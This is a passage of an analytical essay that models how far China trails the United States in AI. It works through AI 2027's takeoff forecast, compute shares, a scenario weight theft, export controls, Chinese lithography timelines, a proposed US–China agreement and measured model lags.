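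Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimated the speed of OpenBrain's takeoff. They started from a superhuman coder, which they assumed would arrive in March 2027. This AI matches the best human coder at the coding in AI research but works much faster and in many copies. Next is a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher at all of AI research, again much faster and in many copies. Then comes a superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the company's best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the median one. The last stage is artificial superintelligence, which is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

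For each step, AI 2027 estimates how long human researchers would need without help from AI or more computing power for training. It then divides that time by a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve when AI helps with the research.

| Milestone | Human-only time to the next | Progress multiplier | Median forecast | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 years, with a 15 percent chance of none | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
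| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 years | 25 | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 years | 250 | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | – | 2,000 | April 2028 | December 2027 |

The multiplier rises during each step. If it grows exponentially with the research completed, from m₁ to m₂, then H years of human research take

calendar time = (H/m₁) × (1 − m₁/m₂)/ln(m₂/m₁)

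The first four years of research would take almost ten months at a constant multiplier of 5, but they take just under five months with the multiplier rising to 25. The next 19 years take 3.6 months and the last 95 take 1.9 months, which agrees with the medians from Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation. Their median for the whole takeoff is about a year, slightly longer than the sum of the steps, because any step could be very slow. The 80 percent range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

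The human-only times depend on a few guesses. To get the 19 years, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that ten years of research would produce an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and that five more would produce a superhuman one. Those five years multiply the total research time by 1.5, from 10 years to 15. The next milestone is twice as far away, so reaching it multiplies the total by 1.5² = 2.25, from 15 years to about 34, which adds 19 years. If the step from median to superhuman took ten years instead of five, the next step would take 60 years instead of 19, and about 11 months of calendar time instead of 3.6.

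The multipliers are no more certain. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher in three ways and got 417, 26 and 24. They settled on 25 because 417 felt too high and the other two methods agreed. Those two methods relied on small surveys, one with eight respondents and the other with five. The multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder comes from the same kind of breakdown that produced the 417.

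The forecast covers one developer. DeepCent's progress comes from separate estimates of chips and security, and from the plot.

### How many chips each project has

According to the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, China had 15 percent and everyone else had 10 percent. The project expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027. The fivefold American advantage over China matters less than the national shares suggest because many companies divide each country's chips. OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent of the world total, and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had barely 1 percent.

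In the story, China's government starts merging its AI companies in mid-2026. A collective led by DeepCent soon uses almost half of the country's AI compute, and over 80 percent of new chips go to a single site beside a nuclear power plant. By 2027 one Chinese project has 10 percent of the world's compute, while the leading American project has 15 to 20 percent. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives similar figures for the end of 2027: 20 percent for the leading American project and 12 percent for China's combined effort.

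The AI Futures Project concluded that China would be three to six months behind through 2028. It did not use a formula to convert compute shares into months, but the result can be checked with the formula derived earlier for two developers with shared software, lag = ln(k)/g. The American project has 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese one.

| Growth of effective compute | Lag if the ratio is 1.5 | Lag if the ratio is 2 |
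|---|---|---|
| 3.4-fold a year (Dean's forecast for the leader's chips, no software progress) | 4.0 months | 6.8 months |
| 10-fold a year | 2.1 months | 3.6 months |
| Software improving 25 times as fast as in 2023 | 6 days | 10 days |

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Davidson described in 2023, the lag is 2.1 to 3.6 months. Only the upper part of that range overlaps with the AI Futures Project's estimate of three to six months. A lag of three to six months would fit effective compute growing four- or fivefold a year, which is slower than AI was already progressing.

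The last row uses Davidson's rate of software progress, 2.5-fold a year, and OpenBrain's August 2027 multiplier. With these values, China's smaller share of chips would put it only days behind if it received every American algorithm immediately. In the story, it is two months behind. For the formula to give two months with a ratio of 2, American algorithms would have to take about 1.7 months to reach China. The lag during the fastest part of the takeoff therefore depends much more on secrecy than on chips, although the AI Futures Project wrote that "in the end, it all comes down to compute."

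The lag also depends heavily on how much each country pools its compute. With OpenAI's and DeepSeek's shares in 2024, the ratio would be between 5 and 10, and the lag at tenfold annual growth would be 8 to 12 months. The AI Futures Project called its assumptions conservative because it supposed that China would quickly pool nearly all its compute, that American companies would hardly pool theirs, and that export controls would stay weak. Changing any of these would lengthen the American lead. In the story, the White House considers giving OpenBrain its American rivals' data centers, which would raise its share to 50 percent. The resulting fivefold ratio would eventually mean a lag of 8.4 months at tenfold annual growth.

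Later data broadly support the American side of the compute forecast. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, close to the project's 75 percent, though the estimate counts chips by owner and not by country. Dean expected the world's stock to grow 2.25-fold a year and the leader's compute 3.4-fold. The stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. These figures don't show whether China would pool its chips.

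### From months to years of progress

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) lists progress multipliers for both companies at several dates. Kokotajlo and Lifland define each company's multiplier as if it had OpenBrain's staff and compute, so DeepCent's multiplier measures how good its AI is. The table below adds two calculations. The calendar lag is the time since OpenBrain had DeepCent's current multiplier, assuming exponential growth between Dean's dates. The last column is OpenBrain's algorithmic progress during that lag, expressed as the time humans would have needed to make it.

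| Date | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | Calendar lag | Gap at human pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 7 months | 8 months |
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 8 months | 14 months |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 1 month | 4 months |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 2.3 months | 3 years |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 1.7 months | 72 years |

The lags roughly match *AI 2027*, in which DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026 and two months behind in August and September 2027. Between August and December 2027 the lag shortens slightly, but the gap measured in years of human research grows from three to 72. The 72-year figure is very uncertain, because Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the final step to superintelligence might take human researchers anywhere from 2.4 years to a million years.

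The last column is again the lag multiplied by the leader's average speed, here OpenBrain's multiplier, so for a given lag the gap rises with the multiplier by construction. DeepCent could close its August gap in less than three years because its own AI also speeds up its research. With OpenBrain's compute, it could repeat OpenBrain's last two months of work in about two months.

The multiplier also applies only to algorithmic progress. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's writers, attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms. Three years of algorithmic progress therefore equals about a year and a half of overall AI progress at the old pace.

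The lag is an assumption. *AI 2027* starts with OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) tells a related story but assumes that two American rivals are only one month behind at the start of 2027. The project shortened the lag because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026.

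*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. These may have made the plot more plausible, but they did not produce an equation for DeepCent. In August 2027, DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute and progresses half as fast, "mainly due to the compute deficit." Yet the multipliers, 10 for DeepCent and 25 for OpenBrain, put DeepCent at 40 percent of OpenBrain's pace before accounting for its smaller compute. The difference between 40 and 50 percent is small, but a model with an equation for the follower would not produce it.

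### What the stolen weights do

DeepCent's lag falls from eight months to one because Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best AI, in February 2027. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model.

The theft of Agent-2 gives DeepCent an AI as good as OpenBrain's, which closes the existing gap in one step. It could also make DeepCent's research about twice as fast once DeepCent has the model running efficiently, because Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, while DeepCent's own AI had sped up its research by only 50%.

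Gan's diffusion term closes a fixed share of the gap every month, which is a reasonable way to represent a steady leak of ideas. A theft of weights needs a different treatment, with a sudden jump in the follower's capability at one date. Afterwards, the follower's own chips determine how quickly it falls behind again. If the two developers then share nothing and their compute is fixed, the lag t months after the theft is

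lag = t × [1 − (C2/C1)^λ]

C1 is the leader's compute and C2 is the follower's. With Gan's λ of 0.5, and with OpenBrain having twice as much compute as DeepCent, DeepCent falls another 0.29 months behind each month. By August, six months after the theft, it would be 1.8 months behind, close to the two months in the story.

Without the theft, a six-month lag in February would have grown to 7.8 months by August. OpenBrain's multiplier was only about 2 at 7.8 months before August, so DeepCent's multiplier in August would have been about 2 instead of 10. The close race in the second half of *AI 2027* therefore depends on one successful operation by Chinese intelligence.

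The date of the theft also matters, because a later theft captures more progress during a takeoff. Closing the gap in December 2026 would have gained DeepCent 14 months of human-pace research, compared with three years in August 2027. In the story, China's leaders wonder in mid-2026 whether to steal Agent-1 or wait for a better model, since OpenBrain would improve its security after a theft.

### Security and sabotage

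In AI 2027, tighter security rules out a second theft. Dean uses a scale from RAND that runs from level 1, which stops amateurs, to level 5, which stops the most capable states. OpenBrain's weights have level 3 protection when China steals them. Their protection reaches level 4 by August 2027 and level 5 by December, with help from the American government.

Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect, because an employee can remember an important idea and repeat it. In Dean's forecast, about 2,000 OpenBrain employees have access to these secrets at the end of 2026, and 20 of them pass information to China. By August 2027, AI does so much of the research that OpenBrain can cut access to 200 people. One spy remains among them, and the American government catches that spy the same month.

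OpenBrain's secrets thus almost stop leaking to China just as its progress becomes fastest. AI 2027 assumes this correlation, which has a large effect on the gap. If secrets had kept leaking, DeepCent could have shared in much of the acceleration.

Dean supports the security estimates partly with polls taken at workshops. In one, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal an American company's frontier weights before 2030. In another, ten participants put the chance that an American government project with 200 top researchers would include a foreign spy or someone under coercion at 51 percent on average, compared with 32 percent for a Chinese project. These answers make a theft plausible, but they are little evidence of whether China would succeed once, several times or never.

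Sabotage widens the gap further. In Dean's account, American cyberattacks reduce DeepCent's multiplier by 40 percent in December 2027. Without the attacks, the multiplier would be about 333 instead of 200, and OpenBrain's would be three times as large as DeepCent's instead of five times.

### Talent, energy and efficient algorithms

Many readers thought that *AI 2027* underestimated China, and the AI Futures Project replied with *Why America Wins*. Some readers pointed to China's talent, since the country has four times America's population and produces twice as many doctorates in science and engineering. The project answered that the United States attracts talented people from around the world, and that more researchers help little when they have to wait for computing power. In its takeoff forecast, a thousandfold increase in talent makes progress only 25 times as fast, so an advantage of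 two to four times "barely even registers."

That comparison understates the effect of talent. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that 30 times as many workers in parallel would make research about three times as fast. If the same power law holds for smaller numbers, four times as many researchers would make it about 1.6 times as fast. They also estimate that a tenfold cut in compute would reduce research speed to 40 percent, which by the same method means that doubling compute would make research about 1.3 times as fast. A fourfold advantage in talent could then outweigh America's advantage in chips for as long as humans do most of the research. The project's argument is stronger after AI takes over the research, because the number of AI researchers also depends on chips.

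**Efficient algorithms.** DeepSeek's R1 model raised the possibility that China could make up for having fewer chips with better algorithms. The AI Futures Project replied that early reports of a $6 million training budget were misleading and that the real cost was probably closer to $1.6 billion. It argued that DeepSeek had succeeded by buying many chips just before export controls took effect, and that American models of the same period probably performed better for their price.

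The project also argued that neither country could keep an algorithmic lead for long. Researchers change jobs, companies publish papers, and a competitor can learn a lot about an AI by talking to it. Very strict secrecy would slow research because many researchers would quit. This argument is a good answer to the claim that China might pull ahead in algorithms, but it also implies a smaller American lead. If algorithms spread within days or weeks, then once AI speeds up research, the formula with shared software gives a lag far below the project's three to six months.

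China can build power plants faster than the United States, but AI 2027 estimated that the United States could power the chips it would have by 2028. Chinese chipmakers were still behind and lacked the most advanced lithography machines, which only one company, in the Netherlands, makes. AI 2027 forecast significant Chinese chip production in the early 2030s if export controls stayed weak, so a later takeoff would, by its account, favor China.

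### What the writers have revised

Since 2025 the writers have changed their estimates of AI progress more than their estimate of China's lag. In July 2025 they pushed back the median date for the superhuman coder by a year and a half, and in December they replaced the takeoff forecast with the AI Futures Model. The chance of reaching superintelligence within a year of automated coding was about 50 percent in the old forecast and is 26 percent in the new model. Part of the drop may come from a change in whose views the numbers represent, since the old forecast was closer to Kokotajlo's than to Lifland's.

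The new model still has only one developer, so it did not produce a new figure for China. In a February 2026 AI Futures Project post, Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. The results for 2025 could not test the pooling of Chinese compute or the theft of Agent-2, because the scenario places those events in 2026 and 2027.

In August 2026, Lifland and his colleagues put the gap at four to eight months. Gan used the middle of that range, six months, for his baseline. *AI 2027* had given the same figure for mid-2026.

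## How the arrival date changes the compute gap

The AI Futures Project expected America to stay ahead if takeoff came in 2027 or 2028, but thought a takeoff in the 2030s would favor China, which could have many more chips by then. The date of takeoff can therefore change the lead even if takeoff speed stays the same.

An earlier arrival date may also mean a faster takeoff, as it tends to in the AI Futures Model. Limits on chip supply are another reason to expect this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they had 20 percent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. After that, their compute could grow only slightly faster than the world's, so compute would grow more slowly during a later takeoff.

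If early takeoffs are fast and happen while America has most of the chips, fast takeoffs will come with large leads. That would be true even if speed had no effect on the lead, because the arrival date affects both. To isolate the effect of speed, a modeler would have to compare fast and slow takeoffs that begin in the same year.

### When China could make its own chips

The AI Futures Project thought that enforcement of export controls would determine how long the American lead lasted. It expected weak enforcement to leave a slight lead in 2027 that would shrink to almost nothing by 2030, and strict enforcement to preserve a strong lead until 2035 or later. These dates are judgments, and the project gave no compute ratio for 2030. Chinese factories alone could hardly close the gap by then, so most of the change would have to come from imports, smuggling or the pooling of Chinese compute.

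The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026) uses the history of the Dutch company ASML to estimate when China could have its own photolithography machines in large-scale commercial use. Chip factories need these machines to print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can make chips down to the 7-nanometer class, which is China's most advanced at present. More advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML sells.

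One method applies the whole industry's timeline to China. The industry took 30 years to get from the first DUV research machine in 1988 to commercial 7-nanometer chips in 2018. The Chinese toolmaker SMEE began in 2002, so the same interval gives 2032. The other method starts from China's best current machine, a 2025 DUV prototype that resembles ASML's machines of 2007. ASML's customers took up to 11 more years to reach commercial 7-nanometer production, which gives 2036.

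| Chinese machines in large-scale commercial use | From the industry's history | From matching machines |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV for 7-nanometer chips | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV for 5-nanometer chips | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

The forecasters treat these dates as starting points. China could be faster because it knows which of ASML's approaches worked, has hired former ASML employees and can take older machines apart. It could be slower because its suppliers have less experience and its chipmakers prefer ASML's machines whenever they can get them. AI could also speed up the work, though physical experiments would still take time. The date at which China makes its own chips may therefore depend on when takeoff happens, since a takeoff could bring it forward.

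Newer reports only weakly support an earlier date for DUV. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, China has begun low-volume production of immersion DUV machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. ASML makes 130 a year. The forecast's milestone is large-scale production of chips, which may come years after the first machines. China also still buys from ASML, accounting for 14 percent of the company's system sales in the second quarter of 2026, down from 19 percent in the first (TrendForce, 2026).

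The forecasters left open how the arrival date of Chinese lithography would change the gap in compute, which depends on more than production. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in August 2026 that the United States and its allies produced 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but that America had only about ten times as much available to use. China makes up much of the difference through permitted purchases, smuggling, chips that foreign factories make for Chinese front companies, and computing power rented abroad. The White House has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

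China's electricity supply could also narrow the gap before its lithography does. IFP points out that China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and is expanding its supply much faster, while new American transmission lines take about ten years to plan, permit and build.

The gap between the leading American and Chinese projects could still widen. If OpenAI and Anthropic reached 80 percent of the world's compute and split it equally, each would have four times as much as a Chinese project with 10 percent. *AI 2027* assumed a ratio between 1.5 and 2. A later arrival date therefore favors China only if its chip supply grows faster than American companies concentrate theirs.

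### From a compute ratio to a lead in months

Several authors have converted a compute advantage into a lead in time. Their estimates can be compared with the earlier formula for developers who share software, lag = ln(k)/g.

**Alexander's estimate.** Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and helped write *AI 2027*, wrote in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025) that America had ten times as much compute as China. He equated this with a lead of one to two years, or half a generation to a full generation of models (such as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5). He gave no derivation. By the formula, a tenfold advantage gives a one-year lead if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and a two-year lead if it grows 3.2-fold. If growth rose to 100-fold a year during a takeoff, the same advantage would give a six-month lead.

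Alexander also used IFP projections of how much compute each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about 1.7 times as much if it allowed large sales of advanced chips.

Such differences would quickly change the overall ratio, because the world's stock of AI compute has been growing fast. Suppose America starts with ten times China's compute and triples its stock in a year. If America adds 31 times as much as China that year, the ratio rises to 18; if it adds 1.7 times as much, the ratio falls to 2.4. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, these ratios correspond to leads of 15 months and between four and five months. One year of export policy could therefore matter more than a difference of several years in the date of takeoff.

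Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible worlds in the same year. In one, the United States has tightened chip controls and curbed distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, it has done neither, and its lead is a few months. Since the date is the same in both, the difference in the lead comes entirely from policy.

Anthropic cites an estimate that stronger controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If both countries use the same software, that ratio gives America a lead of 24 months if effective compute grows 3.3-fold a year, or 12 months if it grows 11-fold. But Anthropic expects AI to speed up its own development. If effective compute grew 100-fold a year, the same ratio would give a lead of only about six months.

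A longer lead would require software to spread more slowly, as it does in Anthropic's first scenario. Anthropic also argues that more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. If America kept those algorithms to itself, its lead could be longer than the formula gives. But Anthropic assumes both leads and does not calculate how much of either comes from chips and how much from secrecy.

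The Institute for Progress (IFP) report links a tenfold compute advantage to a lead of about eight months, less than Alexander's range for the same ratio. By the formula, an eight-month lead implies that effective compute grows about 32-fold a year, which is close to what the report's other figures suggest. IFP thinks training efficiency may improve at least tenfold a year. If it improves tenfold and computing power triples or quadruples, effective compute grows 30- to 40-fold a year, giving a lag of 7.5 to 8.1 months. This agreement is encouraging but could be a coincidence, since IFP based its eight months on past differences between models, not on this calculation.

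IFP estimates that stricter controls could raise the compute ratio to well over 100 and add several months to the lead. At 32-fold growth, a ratio of 100 would add eight months. Citing an American industry estimate, IFP expects preventing distillation to add about seven more months, and it puts the best-case lead at over two years. In the formula with delayed software, adding seven months would require American advances to take ten or eleven months longer to reach China. Much of the possible gain therefore depends on how slowly those advances spread rather than on chips.

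IFP leaves open whether fully automated research would speed up AI progress or merely continue the present trend. It cites company leaders who expect this automation by 2028 and a simple METR model in which AI automates over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032.

| Source | Date of takeoff | Compute ratio | Lag | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, on export controls | 2027–2028, from a separate forecast | Estimated for 2024, then assumed to stay the same | Assumed in the scenario | Calculated separately |
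| Astral Codex Ten | Not given | Estimated, with projections from IFP | Stated without derivation | Not given |
| Anthropic | 2028, assumed | Cited from other studies | Assumed in both scenarios | Not given |
| IFP | Cited from companies and METR | Estimated | Estimated from past models, with assumed policy effects | Left open |

None of these authors calculates both speed and lag from the same equations. The lithography forecast calculates only when China could have certain machines.

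Anthropic, IFP, Alexander and the AI Futures Project also chose their inputs to argue for policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls and sells models that compete with Chinese ones. IFP recommends similar controls. Alexander wanted to show that safety regulation would reduce America's lead only slightly. He estimated that regulation would add 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold. At tenfold annual growth, that is a loss of about three days. The AI Futures Project also argued for stricter controls, although it would have preferred an international agreement. The four sources' shared conclusion that chips matter is weaker evidence than four independent estimates would be, particularly since Alexander relied on IFP's projections.

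### Takeoff in 2028 or 2034

This example uses illustrative numbers to separate the effect of the arrival date from the effect of takeoff speed. Suppose the leading American project has five times as much compute as the leading Chinese one if takeoff begins in 2028, but only twice as much if it begins in 2034. Suppose also that both projects use the same software, that their compute ratio stays constant during takeoff, and that takeoff covers four orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is Davidson's best guess.

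| Start of takeoff | Compute ratio | Growth of effective compute | Length of takeoff | China's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 5 | 10-fold a year | 4 years | 8.4 months |
| 2034 | 2 | 10-fold a year | 4 years | 3.6 months |
| 2028 | 5 | 100-fold a year | 2 years | 4.2 months |
| 2034 | 2 | 100-fold a year | 2 years | 1.8 months |
| 2034 | 2 | 5-fold a year | 5.7 years | 5.2 months |

With equal growth, China's lag is less than half as long in 2034 as in 2028. Takeoff speed is the same in both years, so it cannot explain the difference.

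Now suppose that effective compute grows 100-fold a year if takeoff begins in 2028 but only tenfold if it begins in 2034. The lag is then 4.2 months in the faster takeoff and 3.6 months in the slower one. In this example, raising growth from tenfold to 100-fold a year halves the lag for either start year, but someone who compared only these two takeoffs would conclude that faster growth lengthens it.

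The result also depends on how much slower the later takeoff is. If growth in 2034 is fivefold a year, the lag is 5.2 months, so the early, fast takeoff has the shorter lag. The two lags are equal when the continuous growth rate in 2028 is ln(5)/ln(2), or about 2.3, times the rate in 2034. The gap in effective compute is fivefold in 2028 and twofold in 2034 at any growth rate.

A long takeoff also gives the compute ratio more time to change. These examples assume that the ratio falls by the same percentage each year, from 5 in 2028 to 2 in 2034, and that takeoff begins in 2028. In a four-year takeoff with tenfold growth a year, the ratio falls to 2.7 and China's lag shrinks from 8.4 to 5.2 months. In a two-year takeoff with 100-fold growth a year, the ratio falls to 3.7 and the lag shrinks from 4.2 to 3.4 months.

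### An agreement that sets the speed

The date matters in these examples because each country advances as fast as its chips and software allow. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), also known as Plan A, is a scenario in which an agreement limits both countries. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did nothing, but the agreement delays it until 2040.

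Under the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate existing chips, and move them to data centers that each side can inspect. They set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it simultaneously and at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause once AI is about as capable as the best human geniuses, and use it for safety research before going further.

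Among AI systems that comply, the agreement sets takeoff speed and keeps the lead at zero. Having more chips no longer gives a competitor a longer lead, and raising the ceiling faster would not create a lead either. The AI Futures Project thinks China would accept the agreement partly because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. That motive would be weaker in 2034 if China had nearly caught up by then.

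The agreement would also have to cover what the two countries do with their AI. Alexander gives the example of the American economy growing by 150 percent a year while China's grows by 100 percent. If the two economies started at equal size, the American one would be about nine times the size of China's after ten years. In the scenario, the countries prevent such a gap by confining AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all of them monitor.

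Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He expects China to slow down as well, because much of its progress depends on American advances. But in Gan's equations, the follower still gains on a leader that slows down, so American regulation could shrink the country's lead before China agreed to regulate.

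Cheating could make a country's lead depend on its compute again. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and estimates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Such a project could not easily get new chips, so it would depend on better algorithms. The plan tries to slow algorithmic progress for this reason, but one commenter in the project's online discussion preferred to let algorithms improve and restrict the supply of chips instead. Under the plan, the world keeps building large numbers of chips, so a sudden improvement in algorithms could make AI much more capable very quickly. If a country had enough hidden chips to use that improvement, it could pull ahead despite the agreement.

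## What measured lags say about the models' parameters

Most lags in these models and scenarios were originally someone's judgment. Researchers have also measured lags from test scores and release dates of published AI models. Recent estimates range from three to eight months, and much of the spread comes from differences in what the researchers compared.

### What each measurement compares

Epoch AI compares open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. It scores both on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. For each day, it takes the best open model and finds the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. It averaged four months between January and May 2026, slightly longer than the three months Epoch AI had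 found for January 2023 to October 2025.

Epoch AI uses a lenient rule to decide when an open model has caught up with an older leader. It repeatedly resamples the benchmark results and counts the open model as level if it beats the leader in at least 5 percent of the samples. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag grew from four months to six. The six-month lag fits better with the average gap of 8 index points. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a four-month lag should mean a gap of about 5 points and a six-month lag a gap of about 7.

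The lag between open and closed models is not the same as the lag between Chinese and American models. Until 2024, most of the strongest open models came from American and European companies such as Meta and Mistral. From January 2025 to July 2026, Chinese models set every new record for open models on the index, but Chinese companies also keep some models closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Epoch AI compared the two countries directly and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

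In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The gap depended heavily on the test. On one set of mathematics problems, GPT-5.5, released a day before V4 Pro, scored 100 percent and V4 Pro scored 97 percent. On a private test of rewriting programs in other programming languages, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and V4 Pro scored 44 percent.

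The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models with closed American ones on cybersecurity tasks. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, including one attack with 32 steps, it did about as well as a model released almost seven months earlier. The institute considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests.

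| Source | Comparison | Capability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | China and the United States, since 2023 | General | 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | Five domains | 8 months |
| UK AISI | Two Chinese open models and closed models | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |

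Later measurements fall in the same range. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched GLM-5.2 with a six-month-old model overall and a four-month-old one in cybersecurity. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different general index and put the same model 3.4 months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists lags of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 in cybersecurity and about seven months for open models in reasoning about furniture assembly.

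### One lag, several explanations

The follower in Gan's model stands for China, so the seven- and eight-month figures are the most relevant. They are at the upper end of the four to eight months that the AI Futures Project judged likely. Under the constant-speed equations, a seven-month lag with the same 12-month catch-up time would mean that 70 percent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, compared with 80 percent for a six-month lag.

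A measured lag can't determine δ by itself. The formula from those equations, (1 − a/ν)/δ, can give the same lag for rapid diffusion to a follower that does little research as for slow diffusion to one that does a lot. The lag could also come from a difference in compute between developers who share all their software, in which case it would be ln(k)/g.

| Lag | δ if own research is a fifth of the leader's speed | δ if it is half | Compute ratio k if effective compute grows 10-fold a year | k if it grows 30-fold |
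|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 20 percent | 13 percent | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 7 months | 11 percent | 7 percent | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| 8 months | 10 percent | 6 percent | 4.6 | 9.7 |

The Chinese lag is therefore compatible with both Gan's 10.6 percent a month and 6 percent a month. To choose between them, a modeler needs a second measurement, such as the follower's catch-up time or the share of its progress that the follower makes independently.

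### How much of the efficiency is private

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate shared progress from private techniques. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then fitted the equation

log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

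The period term represents improvements that reach everyone, and the developer term represents a company's lasting advantage. The remainder is whatever distinguishes one model from others by the same company. A tenfold increase in training compute adds 0.79, so any other effect can be converted into an equivalent multiple of compute. The last period's effect, 0.69, is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

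Shared progress therefore made computing power 7.5 times as effective between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5 times as effective each year. That is somewhat faster than the 2.5-fold annual growth Davidson used in 2023. The annual rate is approximate because almost all of the gain had appeared by the end of the middle period in June 2024.

Developers differed in efficiency by up to 61-fold, but that figure compares the most efficient large companies with a group of small developers. Leading competitors were much closer. Converted in the same way, the estimates make OpenAI about 1.5 times as efficient as Alibaba's Qwen team and 4.6 times as efficient as DeepSeek. These differences are uncertain, since the standard error for OpenAI is almost as large as its estimated advantage. When only the larger models are compared, OpenAI's advantage over Qwen rises to about 24-fold.

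If a leader had five times as much compute as its rival and used it 1.5 times as efficiently, it would have 7.5 times its rival's effective compute. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, the rival would lag by 10.5 months. The seven-month lag that Epoch AI measured between China and the United States would require a smaller difference in training compute, faster growth or a smaller private advantage in efficiency.

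Mertens and colleagues found that compute mattered most at the frontier. The top model's training compute grew about 5,000-fold during the period, and the share of the top score explained by scale rose from 77 to 88 percent. That supports models in which the compute ratio largely determines the lead. However, the compute figures for several closed models are outside estimates, and the analysis leaves out reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before answering.

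The equation also gives each developer a single efficiency advantage for the whole period. It can show that some techniques stayed private, but not how many months a technique took to reach other companies, so it does not directly estimate δ.

### The cost of repeating an old result

A follower needs to know how quickly the cost of matching the leader's past results falls. This cost can fall faster than methods improve at the frontier, because the follower can use techniques designed for smaller models and learn from larger ones.

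In Mertens and colleagues' data, the training compute needed to score 15 percent (after correcting for guessing) fell 50-fold among major developers. If that drop took the full 26 months from January 2023, when a model first passed the threshold, to the end of the data, the requirement fell about sixfold a year. With small developers included, it fell 8,000-fold, or about 60-fold a year on the same assumption.

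A more recent comparison is between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that V4 Pro used about a seventh of GPT-5's training compute, and CAISI found the two about equally capable. That would mean the compute needed to reach this capability fell sevenfold in less than nine months, or about 15-fold a year. This estimate relies on a single pair of models, and Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

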